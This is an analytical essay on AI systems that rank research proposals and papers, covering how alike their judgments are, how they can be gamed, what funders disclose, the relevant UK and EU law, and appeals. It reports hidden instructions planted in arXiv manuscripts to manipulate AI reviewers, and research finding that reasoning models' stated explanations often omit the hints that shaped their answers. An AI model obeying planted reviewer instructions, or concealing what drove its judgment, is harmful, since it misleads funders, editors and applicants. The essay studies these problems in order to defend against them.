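Voting doesn't remove errors that most models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them. A fund that averaged several models' rankings could miss a good but unusual proposal in the same way.

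Judgements of research show a similar pattern. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026), 45 scientists assessed the individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers. Pairs of AI reviewers shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had raised, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel could help it identify more issues, but each further AI reviewer would add much less.

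### Whether research ideas are becoming more alike

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers and led to 22% less engagement between scientists in follow-on work. Yet scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. A scientist therefore has good reason to adopt AI even if the field becomes narrower. Hao and colleagues also found that research using AI was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's existing popularity and funding priority made almost no difference.

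*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited. Both results can be true, because each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the papers together cover fewer subjects. Neither study shows how rankings affect research, since most of these scientists used AI to carry out research they had already chosen.

In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked one model to suggest a research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, based on their biographies and publication titles. Four of the researchers received near-duplicates, all about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. Although the suggestions overall had not collapsed into a few ideas, the same overlap among thousands of researchers could crowd some topics.

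Such results need a human comparison, which this small test lacked. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a well-known claim that language models' answers converge. When they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 81% of the answers compared it to a river, but the rest used many other images. Much of the similarity in the original study arose because the models were answering the same question. Some similarity remained beyond that, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

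### Writing for a machine judge

Researchers can also change how they describe their work. In July 2025, 18 manuscripts on arXiv contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, according to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025). The instructions ranged from simple commands to write a positive review to detailed evaluation frameworks. The paper rejects the defence that such text catches reviewers who use AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently served the manuscript authors' interests.

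Open rewriting may matter more, because most venues allow it. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 conference submissions without running new experiments, for about $0.25 per paper. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewritten papers were also 6.5% more similar to each other than the originals, so writing for the same judge may remove some of the differences between papers that a judge should notice.

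*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers repeatedly revised a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer while keeping its evidence fixed. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and some criticisms of unchanged weaknesses softened or disappeared. There is still little evidence that such methods have changed real acceptance decisions.

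Proposals may be easier to game than papers because they contain few results to check. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) gave a judge 26 pairs of research ideas. Each pair contained the version of an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. The judge read only the final texts and preferred the rewrite in ten pairs.

Safety researchers might describe a danger more mildly in their proposals than the evidence warranted if they believed that an AI judge marked down negative language, as DeepSeek-R1 may have done with human-written papers about risks. A system trained on those proposals would then learn from the milder descriptions.

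### Who gains, and which safety problems disappear

Compounding favours the topics that are already ahead in the record the system learns from. In Silva's count of 2,182 safety papers, about 72% were on a few technical subjects and only 28 papers were mainly about dangers such as deception and biological risk. If these were one year's papers and the remaining papers formed a third group, an exponent of 1.5 would reduce the 28 to about four the next year. People who put catastrophic risk first would then lose much of the research they care about most.

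A system trained on grants from the largest safety funders would give different topics the early advantage. It would probably preserve work on catastrophic risk and crowd out research on biased hiring tools. Either system would put research on how human supervisors lose vigilance and on newly discovered failures at a disadvantage, because both topics start with few papers and few grants.

Established laboratories gain when highly ranked topics keep attracting more research, because they already have the data, equipment and publications in those topics. Model developers gain if those topics also improve their products. The public can gain too when a topic deserves its high rank, since a large research community shares tools and checks results faster than a small one. Problems whose importance becomes clear slowly are most at risk, because the researchers who understood them may have moved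 to other topics by the time their expertise is needed.

### Whether human panels already do the same

Winning one grant helped researchers win more long before anyone automated funding decisions. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a competition in which applicants who narrowly won a grant later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly missed. The winners had more resources for further applications, and some of the losers stopped competing.

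This effect can fade. *Early-career setback and future career impact* followed similar applicants to the US National Institutes of Health. Those who narrowly missed a grant received $290,000 less per person from the agency over the next five years, but the gap disappeared in the following five. They also later outperformed the narrow winners, so the original decisions poorly predicted who would do the best work.

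Human judgement is also noisy. In 2014 and 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. This inconsistency is unfair to authors, but it gives an unusual project a real chance of success on its next attempt. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel out because they are spread over many people with different expertise, whereas AI reviewers share the same errors. In their data, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores.

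The argument is weaker for fashion and prestige, which can sway most members of a human panel in the same direction. Automation would probably increase this effect most where many funders rely on a few similar models, and would add little to it where one fund treats a ranking as one opinion among several.

The evidence on correction is more favourable to automation. Zou and colleagues reduced the reward for ideas from families that usually scored well, but exempted the best idea in each family. The corrected system produced more varied methods, and the share of tasks on which at least one of its top three ideas worked rose from 79% to 83%. Xu and colleagues chose each researcher's suggestion by the formula

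fit with the researcher − λ × similarity to the closest suggestion already chosen

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In a test with 95 researchers, the average similarity between a suggestion and its closest neighbour fell from 0.663 to 0.608, while the suggestions kept 99.9% of their fit, as judged by a language model. Anthropic's agents also found more novel methods when a filter rejected familiar ones, although the novel method did better than the usual one in audits for power seeking and worse in audits for sycophancy.

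No funder could change the habits of thousands of human reviewers so quickly. But somebody has to notice the narrowing first, and varied wording can hide it. A fund could sort its applications by topic every year and estimate the exponent for any two topics that start with unequal shares:

exponent = ln(A/B next year) / ln(A/B this year)

If the result stayed above 1 for several years while the leading topic's findings were no better than its rival's, the fund would have reason to suspect that its ranking was helping create the lead.

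## What would have to be disclosed about the priorities

A fund has the system's settings and its past applications, so it can check whether its ranking is narrowing a field. A rejected applicant or a journalist usually sees only the list of winners. Nobody can tell from that list whether the hiring study lost because the fund cares more about catastrophe, because its raters knew little about discrimination, or because the model predicted that the study would fail.

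### Seven things an outsider needs

- The prediction target, stated as a measurement. "Scientific impact" is too vague, while "more citations than another paper from the same field and year" lets a reader work out whom the target favours.
- The source of the labels and the rules for selecting them. This includes who chose the raters, how many labels each one supplied and which cases the developers dropped.
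- The full instructions and rubric, with the name and version of the model. A summary could leave out the one word that tilts the scores, and a new version of the model can change the ranking while the rubric stays the same.
- Any numerical weights and the rule for combining scores, including rates of exchange between deaths, money and unfair treatment.
- The topics that cannot enter the pool, or that a filter removes before anyone reads them.
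- The financial interests of whoever supplies the model, the labels and the money.
- A test of how far the ranking moves when each of these choices changes.

A test of which choices decided the result would be the most important disclosure, because readers might be unable to tell this even if a fund published everything else. For example, a 40% weight on catastrophic risk might determine every grant or none, depending on the proposals.

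### How to run a sensitivity test

1. The fund freezes the pool of proposals and ranks it several times with the normal settings, to see how much the ranking moves when nothing has changed.
2. It changes one choice and keeps the rest. It might replace predicted citations with predicted experimental results, or one company's model with another's.
3. It counts how many pairs of proposals swapped places and how much money moved, and compares both figures with the movement in the repeats.
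4. It adds some proposals that the eligibility rules or filters had excluded, and checks whether any would have won.
5. It changes several choices together, because two changes that do little separately may matter in combination. Seven choices with two settings each give 128 combinations, which an AI system could run cheaply.
6. It publishes all the results, including changes that made no difference, and marks each change as mainly a forecast or mainly a value judgement.

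A simple measure of the money that moved is

share of money moved = ½ × Σ |new grant − old grant| ÷ total budget

In the earlier example with two evaluators and a $100,000 budget, switching from the S-process to averaging moved about $32,000, even though neither evaluator had changed their mind.

The fund can also report the weights at which the winner changes. Suppose it takes a weighted average of the three evaluators' project scores from the first example. The table shows the results as the evaluator who puts catastrophic risk first gets more weight and the other two share the rest equally.

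| Weight on the evaluator who puts catastrophic risk first | Interpretability | Biased hiring tools | Product reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 9.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| 50% | 11.8 | 19.3 | 18.0 |
| 80% | 16.7 | 16.1 | 10.8 |

The reliability project wins below a weight of about 41%, the hiring study wins from there to about 78%, and the interpretability project wins above that. With equal weights, the interpretability project would need a 49% chance of success to win, instead of the 20% the evaluators gave it. From these figures, its supporters would know that they had to either persuade the fund to care much more about catastrophe or bring evidence that such projects succeed more than twice as often as the evaluators think.

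Khosrowi ends his paper with five recommendations, which also include sensitivity studies. He wants developers to stop presenting these systems as mere predictors and to explain how a prediction supports a recommendation. They should name their targets and study which unwanted features come with them. They should simulate how researchers might respond to the rankings, and test how a system's recommendations change with the target. They should state what role they intend the system to play and which of its features justify that role. Developers and users should also set up experiments that measure how working with such a system affects the speed, variety and originality of research. These recommendations cover the design and study of the systems but not the financial interests of the people who configure them, so a fund could follow all five and still conceal that the model's developer had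 a project in the pool.

### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

It would be easier to ask the model why it ranked one proposal higher, but its answer may not describe the computation that produced the ranking. A model generates an explanation as it generates any other text, so the explanation can be plausible but wrong.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The name of a famous university could similarly raise a grant proposal's score without appearing in the stated reasons.

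Those models are now old, and the experiment did not involve ranking proposals, where a model's explanations might be more or less reliable.

Explanations are most useful as a source of guesses to test. In the TASTE experiments, models' explanations often focused on how well a proposal answered the question, though the rubric had told them to ignore this. Baig and colleagues then hid the question, and the models agreed with the raters more often on proposals written for the same question. Bao and colleagues' work on conference reviews suggests treating people's explanations with the same caution, since reviewers' written comments were also a poor guide to what they rewarded.

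The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing a system before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A fund could oversee its prioritizer the same way, by running the sensitivity test before adopting it, logging every ranking with the settings that produced it, and rerunning disputed cases with one detail changed.

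### What TASTE discloses

TASTE is a benchmark and doesn't award grants, but its developers have described their choices in unusual detail, so it is a fair test of the list.

| Item | What its developers disclose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Agreement with experienced safety researchers' overall scores | Full |
| Labels | The raters' experience, the filters and how many labels each rater supplied; the data only on request | Partial |
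| Instructions and rubric | The rubric the raters used, printed in the paper | Full |
| Weights | None, because each rater combined importance, novelty and other qualities privately | Missing |
| Excluded topics | Most research on models' internal computations, with the reason | Full |
| Financial interests | The developers' ties to Anthropic, and the rule that ideas had to be useful to the company | Partial |
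| Sensitivity test | The effects of discussion, confidence, score gaps and hiding the question, but no raters from outside the safety community | Partial |

The missing weights are hard to supply without the benchmark's data. Raters scored each proposal overall and separately for its high-level idea and its approach, but the benchmark uses only the overall score. Somebody with the data could estimate how much the idea and the approach each contributed to it. Baig and colleagues share the data with AI safety researchers who fill in a form. This may help keep the test pairs out of future models' training data, where their presence would make high scores meaningless. But the people most likely to question the idea of safety behind the benchmark, such as researchers who study discrimination, may not qualify for access.

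An outsider could largely rebuild the labeled training data for Tong and colleagues' Scientific Judge, because citation counts are public and the rule for selecting pairs is exact. TASTE's target is closer to what a safety fund wants but harder for outsiders to check.

### Britain's transparency standard and funders' rules

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) already requires central government to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. This includes pilots, and tools that score or triage cases even if a person makes the final decision. The policy covers decisions that affect organisations as well as individuals, including decisions about who receives money from a programme.

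A department that used AI to rank grant applications would therefore probably have to publish a record. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was in the first group the policy applied to. The AI Security Institute is part of that department, so the duty would probably extend to a tool for scoring proposals to the institute's Alignment Project. It is less clear whether the policy covers UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. The policy doesn't name UKRI, and it covers bodies at arm's length from ministers only if they provide public services or routinely deal with the public.

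The policy covers decisions about particular people and organisations but generally leaves out analytical models that support broad policy. A department that used one AI system to choose which subjects to fund and another to sort the applications would need a record for the second but probably not for the first, even though the choice of subjects could exclude the hiring study before anyone applied.

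The UK government's guidance, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), divides each record into two tiers. The first gives the public a short description of what the tool does and why, and the second gives journalists and specialists more detail, including who is accountable for it. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. The guidance uses the example of an invented algorithm that assigns children to secondary schools by applying admissions criteria the council has already published. A research funder could do the same by publishing its rubric separately. The standard requests only general information, so a department could complete a record without publishing its full instructions or weights.

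According to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), public bodies had published 36 records over the previous few months, ten of them from devolved and local government. The mandatory standard doesn't apply to charities or companies, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and any AI developer that ranks its own projects.

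Funders' rules on AI mostly govern reviewers and applicants. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, largely because reviewers can't know where a confidential proposal goes once they upload it. UKRI told its assessors in 2024 not to use generative AI in their assessments. In 2023 the European Research Council's governing scientists accepted that applicants use AI for tasks such as searching the literature, but held them fully responsible for what they submit.

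Banning reviewers from using AI helps keep undisclosed prioritizers out of the process. A reviewer who secretly pastes proposals into a chatbot brings in that model's preferences without the funder or the applicants knowing. But these bans don't require funders to tell applicants what the funders' own screening systems reward, and the "la Caixa" Foundation uses AI for screening.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers research rankings

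The EU AI Act puts its main duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Its *Annex III* lists uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and the Commission can change it only through a further legal act that meets conditions set out in the law. A system that only ranks research proposals is not high-risk under Annex III because the list does not include that use.

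Some related uses are on the list because it covers several kinds of judgement about people. The table applies the legal text to five cases. Its answers are interpretations, since the guidelines are still a draft and don't discuss research grants.

| Use of the system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores projects proposed by universities or companies | No | It judges projects, not people |
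| Chooses people for a paid research fellowship | Probably | It selects people for work or training |
| Scores a self-employed researcher's proposal partly on past publications | Unclear | It may in effect judge the person |
| Assigns projects to employees according to their past behaviour | Yes | The list includes allocating tasks in this way |
| Gives computing time to the most promising experiment | No | It judges no one |

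The unclear case depends on a distinction the European Commission draws for contracts. A system that evaluates responses to a request for proposals isn't high-risk just because a self-employed person might send one, but it can become high-risk if it in effect selects or excludes the person instead of the proposal. Giving the model an applicant's publication record affects how newcomers rank, and if regulators treated grants the same way, it could also make the system high-risk.

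A public funder might also wonder whether the entry for essential public benefits covers research grants. They are a poor fit, because the entry's examples are healthcare, social security and housing support, and people who apply for those are typically dependent and vulnerable.

A listed use would stay listed even if a human reviewer were added. The developer can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting file formats, but not if it builds profiles of individuals. The Act also excludes systems that developers make and use solely for scientific research. This exclusion might cover an agent choosing its own next experiment, but it is harder to apply to a funder's screening tool, because the tool's purpose is to distribute money.

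The high-risk rules do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to a timeline, updated in October 2026, in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for Annex III uses start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards companies would follow. They published one standard in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

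Even then, an outsider might learn little about a fellowship tool's priorities. Developers of high-risk systems must document what a system is designed to optimise for, which is close to the first item on the disclosure list. But this documentation is for regulators, and fellowship applicants have no general right to read it.

### What disclosure could cost

Applicants could use a published rubric to game the ranking. How much harm this does depends on what they learn. If a fund discloses that it gives half its weight to catastrophic risk, applicants have a reason to propose different projects, which is what the fund wants. But they would have a reason to change only their wording if they learned that the fund's model scores proposals higher when they use the word "we". A fund that discovers a cue like that should first try to remove its effect, and could reasonably keep the cue secret until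 it has done so.

Secrecy offers less protection than it seems to, because applicants can test drafts on any commercial model, and AI reviewers agree with each other enough to make this worthwhile. Secrecy also favours people who know the fund's staff, past raters or successful applicants and can learn from them what the system rewards.

The sensitivity test is harder to run and report when proposals are confidential. A fund with 700 applications can report that 12% of pairs changed places without exposing anyone, but if a fund with only three reported that a study fell from first place to last, it would reveal whose study it was. Running the test on several companies' models would also send unpublished ideas to each of those companies, some of which may be working on the same problem. The fund could instead run open-weight models on its own computers, or test the system on old proposals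 with the applicants' permission.

Some research details are dangerous to disclose. A rubric for work on biological weapons might describe the experiments most useful to an attacker, and a list of excluded topics could point to them. The fund can usually publish the categories and withhold specific examples. It should be able to disclose how much weight it gives to biological risk, since that figure would not help anyone build a weapon.

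When a public body withholds a field under the British policy, the UK government recommends leaving the field in the record, marking it exempt and giving a general reason. It also warns that using commercial confidentiality too broadly would defeat the policy's purpose, and expects companies that sell tools for public decisions to accept this level of openness. If a fund marked its withheld items in the same way, readers could see that it had withheld, for instance, two of its seven items, and ask whether its reasons were good enough.

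## How researchers and the public could challenge a ranking

Publishing a ranking's priorities doesn't oblige anyone to answer objections to them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study that found that Canada's public register of federal AI systems lets people see the systems but not contest them. It notes that New York City requires bias audits but leaves remedies to other bodies. Contestability requires that affected people be able to challenge a decision or its criteria and have them changed.

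Suppose the study of how human supervisors lose vigilance comes near the bottom of the ranking by the fund's AI system, and the fund rejects the study. Researchers and the public could challenge three things.

| What is challenged | Who could object | Possible grounds | Who would decide | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score | The applicants | The system misread the proposal or lacked important evidence | A reviewer who took no part in the rejection | This proposal's place in the ranking |
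| The criteria | Applicants as a group, other researchers, people affected by AI | The rubric penalises problems that have no benchmark | The fund's board, or a public panel | The rubric and weights for later rounds |
| The authority of whoever set the criteria | Donors, voters, employees, the public | Those who chose the criteria have a conflict of interest, or nobody speaks for the people at risk | The donors, a court or a legislature | Who sets the criteria |

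A successful challenge at one level may achieve little at another. Correcting a mistake in the team's budget won't save the proposal if the rubric gives no credit to problems without a benchmark. Even if the board rewrites the rubric, the team may have to wait a year to reapply.

### Showing that a score is wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. People who contest a decision argue that it was wrong from the start, while people who seek recourse accept that it was right and change something about themselves or their application to get a different one. Most technical research has focused on recourse, and decision makers have little incentive to supply evidence that people could use to contest their decisions.

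Standard explanations are weak evidence for a challenge. If an explanation showed that the vigilance study would score higher with a larger budget and no other change, the team could reasonably suspect a fault in the system. But the fault might affect only slightly different proposals and leave this one's score correct. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger grounds:

- The system used wrong information. It might have read the study's five-year budget as the cost of a single year.
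- The system lacked evidence that would have changed the result, such as a pilot in which supervisors missed more planted errors each month.
- Other models that are just as accurate, and that the developers could equally well have chosen, disagree.

The third ground comes with a useful formula:

chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that accept, share that reject)

If six of ten equally good models reject a study and four accept it, either four or six of the models are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. A fund could report this figure to each applicant and let them rerun the system a few times with corrected information.

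These grounds work best when a decision depends on a fact the system could get wrong, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Challengers could use them to show that the system misjudged the study's chance of success, but not that the fund gives too little weight to tired supervisors. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside challenges to a decision maker's values.

### Four conditions for a fair decision about priorities

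Health services have faced this problem for decades because people disagree about which patients should come first. In 1997 Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed a procedure for health insurers called accountability for reasonableness, which *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* applies to research. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, the procedure assumes that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. The table applies the procedure's four conditions to the vigilance study.

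| Condition | What it requires | For the rejected study |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The decision and its reasons are public | The fund states that the system predicted few citations and that this decided the result |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people would accept the reasons as relevant | Few citations is a poor reason to reject work on catching dangerous errors. A better one would be that another team has nearly finished the same study |
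| Appeal | People can dispute the decision, and the fund can revise it in light of new information | The team submits its pilot results to a new reviewer |
| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that the other three happen | An outside body checks the fund's reasons and publishes how many appeals succeed |

The fund could meet all four conditions and still reject the study. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* distinguishes a right decision from a legitimate one, which is made by an appropriate body in an appropriate way. A person can accept a fair trial's verdict as legitimate while believing the jury got it wrong. The team might similarly accept a reasoned rejection from a fund that puts other risks first.

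Whether a ranking meets the relevance condition depends on who judges the reasons behind it. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* assessed a programme to shorten hospital waiting times in Ontario. Experts had mostly used similar, defensible reasons, but the public had taken no part in any decision. The paper concludes that the programme only partly met the condition, because nobody could know whether the public would have chosen the same reasons. A panel of safety researchers reviewing their colleagues' rubric would have the same weakness.

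### What data-protection law gives an applicant

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. A fund that relied on consent would still have to let applicants state their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

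The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The court ruled that the score counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted, the duty to explain would fall on the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

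If a fund buys its rankings from an outside company, the ruling might give an individual who applied for a research fellowship rights against that company, even if a programme officer signed every rejection letter. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the result depended on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, human reviewers restored 38% of the proposals that the algorithms had flagged, so a court would probably not treat those flags as decisions.

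Human review may therefore remove the legal right without making the decision easier to challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that when a person makes the final decision, an applicant also needs to know how that person used the model's recommendation.

The article protects only individuals, so a university or nonprofit whose proposal ranked low could not rely on it. A researcher named in the proposal would have to show that the decision was about them personally. The people whom unsafe AI might harm have no claim either, since the fund made no decision about them. The right also applies to a particular decision, so it would be an awkward way to challenge a rubric.

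In February 2025, in a case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to see their data, test other inputs and learn how much equally good models disagree, but no court has ruled that it does.

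Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states dropped the change in their first compromise text, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

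### Appeals that somebody has to answer

Research on contestable AI is about making systems open to challenge throughout their life, including while people are designing them. Kars Alfrink's group reviewed this work and drew up a framework of five system features and six development practices. The features include ways to request human review and tools that let outsiders examine the system. The practices include bringing affected people into arguments about the design before anyone uses the system. The framework suggests what designers might try, but *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) acknowledges that nobody had validated it. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues still found in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (2024) that little of the field's knowledge had been evaluated with practitioners.

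A human appeal panel is the most familiar design. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets out what would make such a panel more than a formality. People must know that they can appeal and how, impartial reviewers must have guaranteed access to the records, and a successful appeal must lead to a remedy. The organisation that made the disputed decision must not choose which appeals get a hearing. Reviewers should also be free of competing interests that applicants can't see, a problem with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisory panel.

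Automation can still save reviewers work when applicants are allowed to appeal. The "la Caixa" Foundation's screening rejected 76 proposals and saved between 228 and 304 reviews. If all 76 applicants had appealed and two people had reread each proposal, the appeals would have taken 152 reviews, and the screening would still have saved at least 76 reviews.

More seriously, appeals may favour the well connected. A large university has staff who know how to write an appeal, while an unknown researcher may not want to annoy one of the few funders in the field. A fund can check for this by publishing appeal rates and success rates by type of institution. It can also reduce the problem by re-examining a random sample of rejections, whether or not the applicants appealed. The sample would have to be fairly large, because if reviewers found three mistakes among 20 rejected proposals, the true error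 rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

### Several rankers and open weights

A fund could run several rankers with different values, preferably built on different models, and publish every list, instead of relying on an appeal panel to correct a single ranking afterward. Readers could then see disagreements that an average would hide, and donors could follow the list closest to their own values. Someone has to decide which values get a ranker, so outsiders should be able to propose a ranker.

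Alternatively, users could set the weights themselves. With the figures used earlier, the winner depends on how much weight the evaluator who puts catastrophic risk first gets. Suppose 100 people each choose that weight:

| Weight chosen | People | Project that wins at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 | Product reliability |
| 50% | 30 | Biased hiring tools |
| 85% | 25 | Interpretability |

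The average weight is just under 50%, so the hiring study gets the money, although it comes first under only 30 people's weights. If the fund counted first choices instead, the reliability project would win with 45. Using the average is defensible here because the hiring study would beat either rival in a head-to-head vote. But a fund that lets the public set the weights and then quietly chooses how to combine them keeps much of the control.

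### Lotteries and money for dissenters

The disagreements among TASTE's raters suggest that many proposals are too close for any ranking to separate reliably. A cut-off between the 20th and 21st proposals may reflect little more than chance or a small bias in the model. A partial lottery makes the role of chance explicit. A fund with 100 proposals and money for 20 might fund the best 12, reject the weakest 70, and draw the other eight at random from the remaining 18. Each of those 18 would have a 44% chance, and a slight bias toward a famous university could no longer affect which of them were funded.

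New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a lottery in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. A panel first removes applications that don't meet the criteria. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants and reported in 2020 that 63% of the 126 respondents supported the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40% supported a lottery and 37% opposed it. Only 39% of the people contacted replied, and past winners were more supportive of the lottery than unsuccessful applicants.

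The Swiss National Science Foundation estimates a range of plausible ranks for each proposal using a statistical method, and can draw lots among those whose range includes the funding line. This suits an automated prioritizer well because more proposals enter the lottery when the ranking is more uncertain.

A lottery can't help a proposal that the criteria have already excluded or put near the bottom, so the vigilance study would lose before the draw. A fund could help it more by setting aside a tenth of its budget for projects that the system ranks low but one person strongly supports. Denmark's Villum Foundation has used a similar rule in one of its programmes, letting each reviewer pick one application to fund even if the other reviewers disagree.

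The reserved projects would also test the prioritizer. If they did as well as the highly ranked ones over several years, the fund would have good evidence that its ranking was overlooking good projects. But if the people who wrote the rubric also chose the reserved projects, the reserve might only fund their own second choices.

### Letting the public set the criteria

The largest experiments in letting the public set criteria concern how AI models should behave, not which research to fund. In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers wrote a set of principles from the statements that had broad support across groups, and about half of these principles overlapped with Anthropic's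 own.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The first model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and the two did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. The organisers still had a lot of influence, because they wrote the first statements, removed some of the public's and translated the rest into principles.

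In a related exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses, compared their views with its Model Spec, and found that they mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some parts of the document but postponed or declined other changes. The exercise would fall around the middle of Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation, which runs from manipulation up to citizen control, because OpenAI kept the final decision. *Between Niti and Nyaya* puts most participatory AI on the rungs for informing and consulting people.

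Medicine has more experience with public influence over research. The James Lind Alliance brings patients, carers and clinicians together in partnerships to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments in these priorities with those in registered trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that the partnerships wanted studied, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. Including patients can therefore produce a very different agenda from the one companies pursue, though the comparison doesn't show that the patients and clinicians were right.

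Few members of the public know much about AI safety, which is a strong reason to leave forecasts to experts but a much weaker reason to leave value judgments to them. Knowing how a language model works doesn't make anyone an authority on how much discrimination matters compared with a small chance of catastrophe. A fund could have experts estimate each project's chance of success and likely effects, then have a panel of the public decide how much weight each effect gets after hearing from experts who disagree. The panel's choices would still depend partly on who wrote its briefing, so people who prioritize present harms and people who prioritize catastrophic risk should each write part of it.

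Even a well-informed panel can't directly represent future people or everyone abroad whom AI might affect. It could include members assigned to argue for these groups, but nobody could confirm that those members had judged the groups' interests correctly.

### Rankings inside companies

Most of these designs assume an applicant or a fund that wants to look fair. When a company's agents choose its next experiment, outsiders haven't applied for anything and may not know that a ranking exists. Under the GDPR, they have nothing to contest unless the system makes a decision about a person. Outsiders therefore mostly can't appeal against a company's internal ranking.

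People inside the company can challenge a ranking. An employee whose safety project loses computing time could appeal to a committee that includes people from outside the product teams. The company could then report the number and results of these appeals to its board. The OpenAI Foundation could use its authority over OpenAI to demand the same information. Neither route would help much if the committee or the board had the same commercial interests as the people who set the ranking.

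Outsiders can also influence a ranking without seeing it. A public panel could publish its own list of neglected safety problems, and researchers could compare that list each year with the companies' published work. Legislators could require particular safety tests or make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, which would change which research is most profitable to rank first. Companies could object that outsiders lack the confidential evidence behind the companies' choices. An independent reviewer with access to that evidence could check whether it justifies those choices, as long as the company couldn't decide which rankings the reviewer saw.
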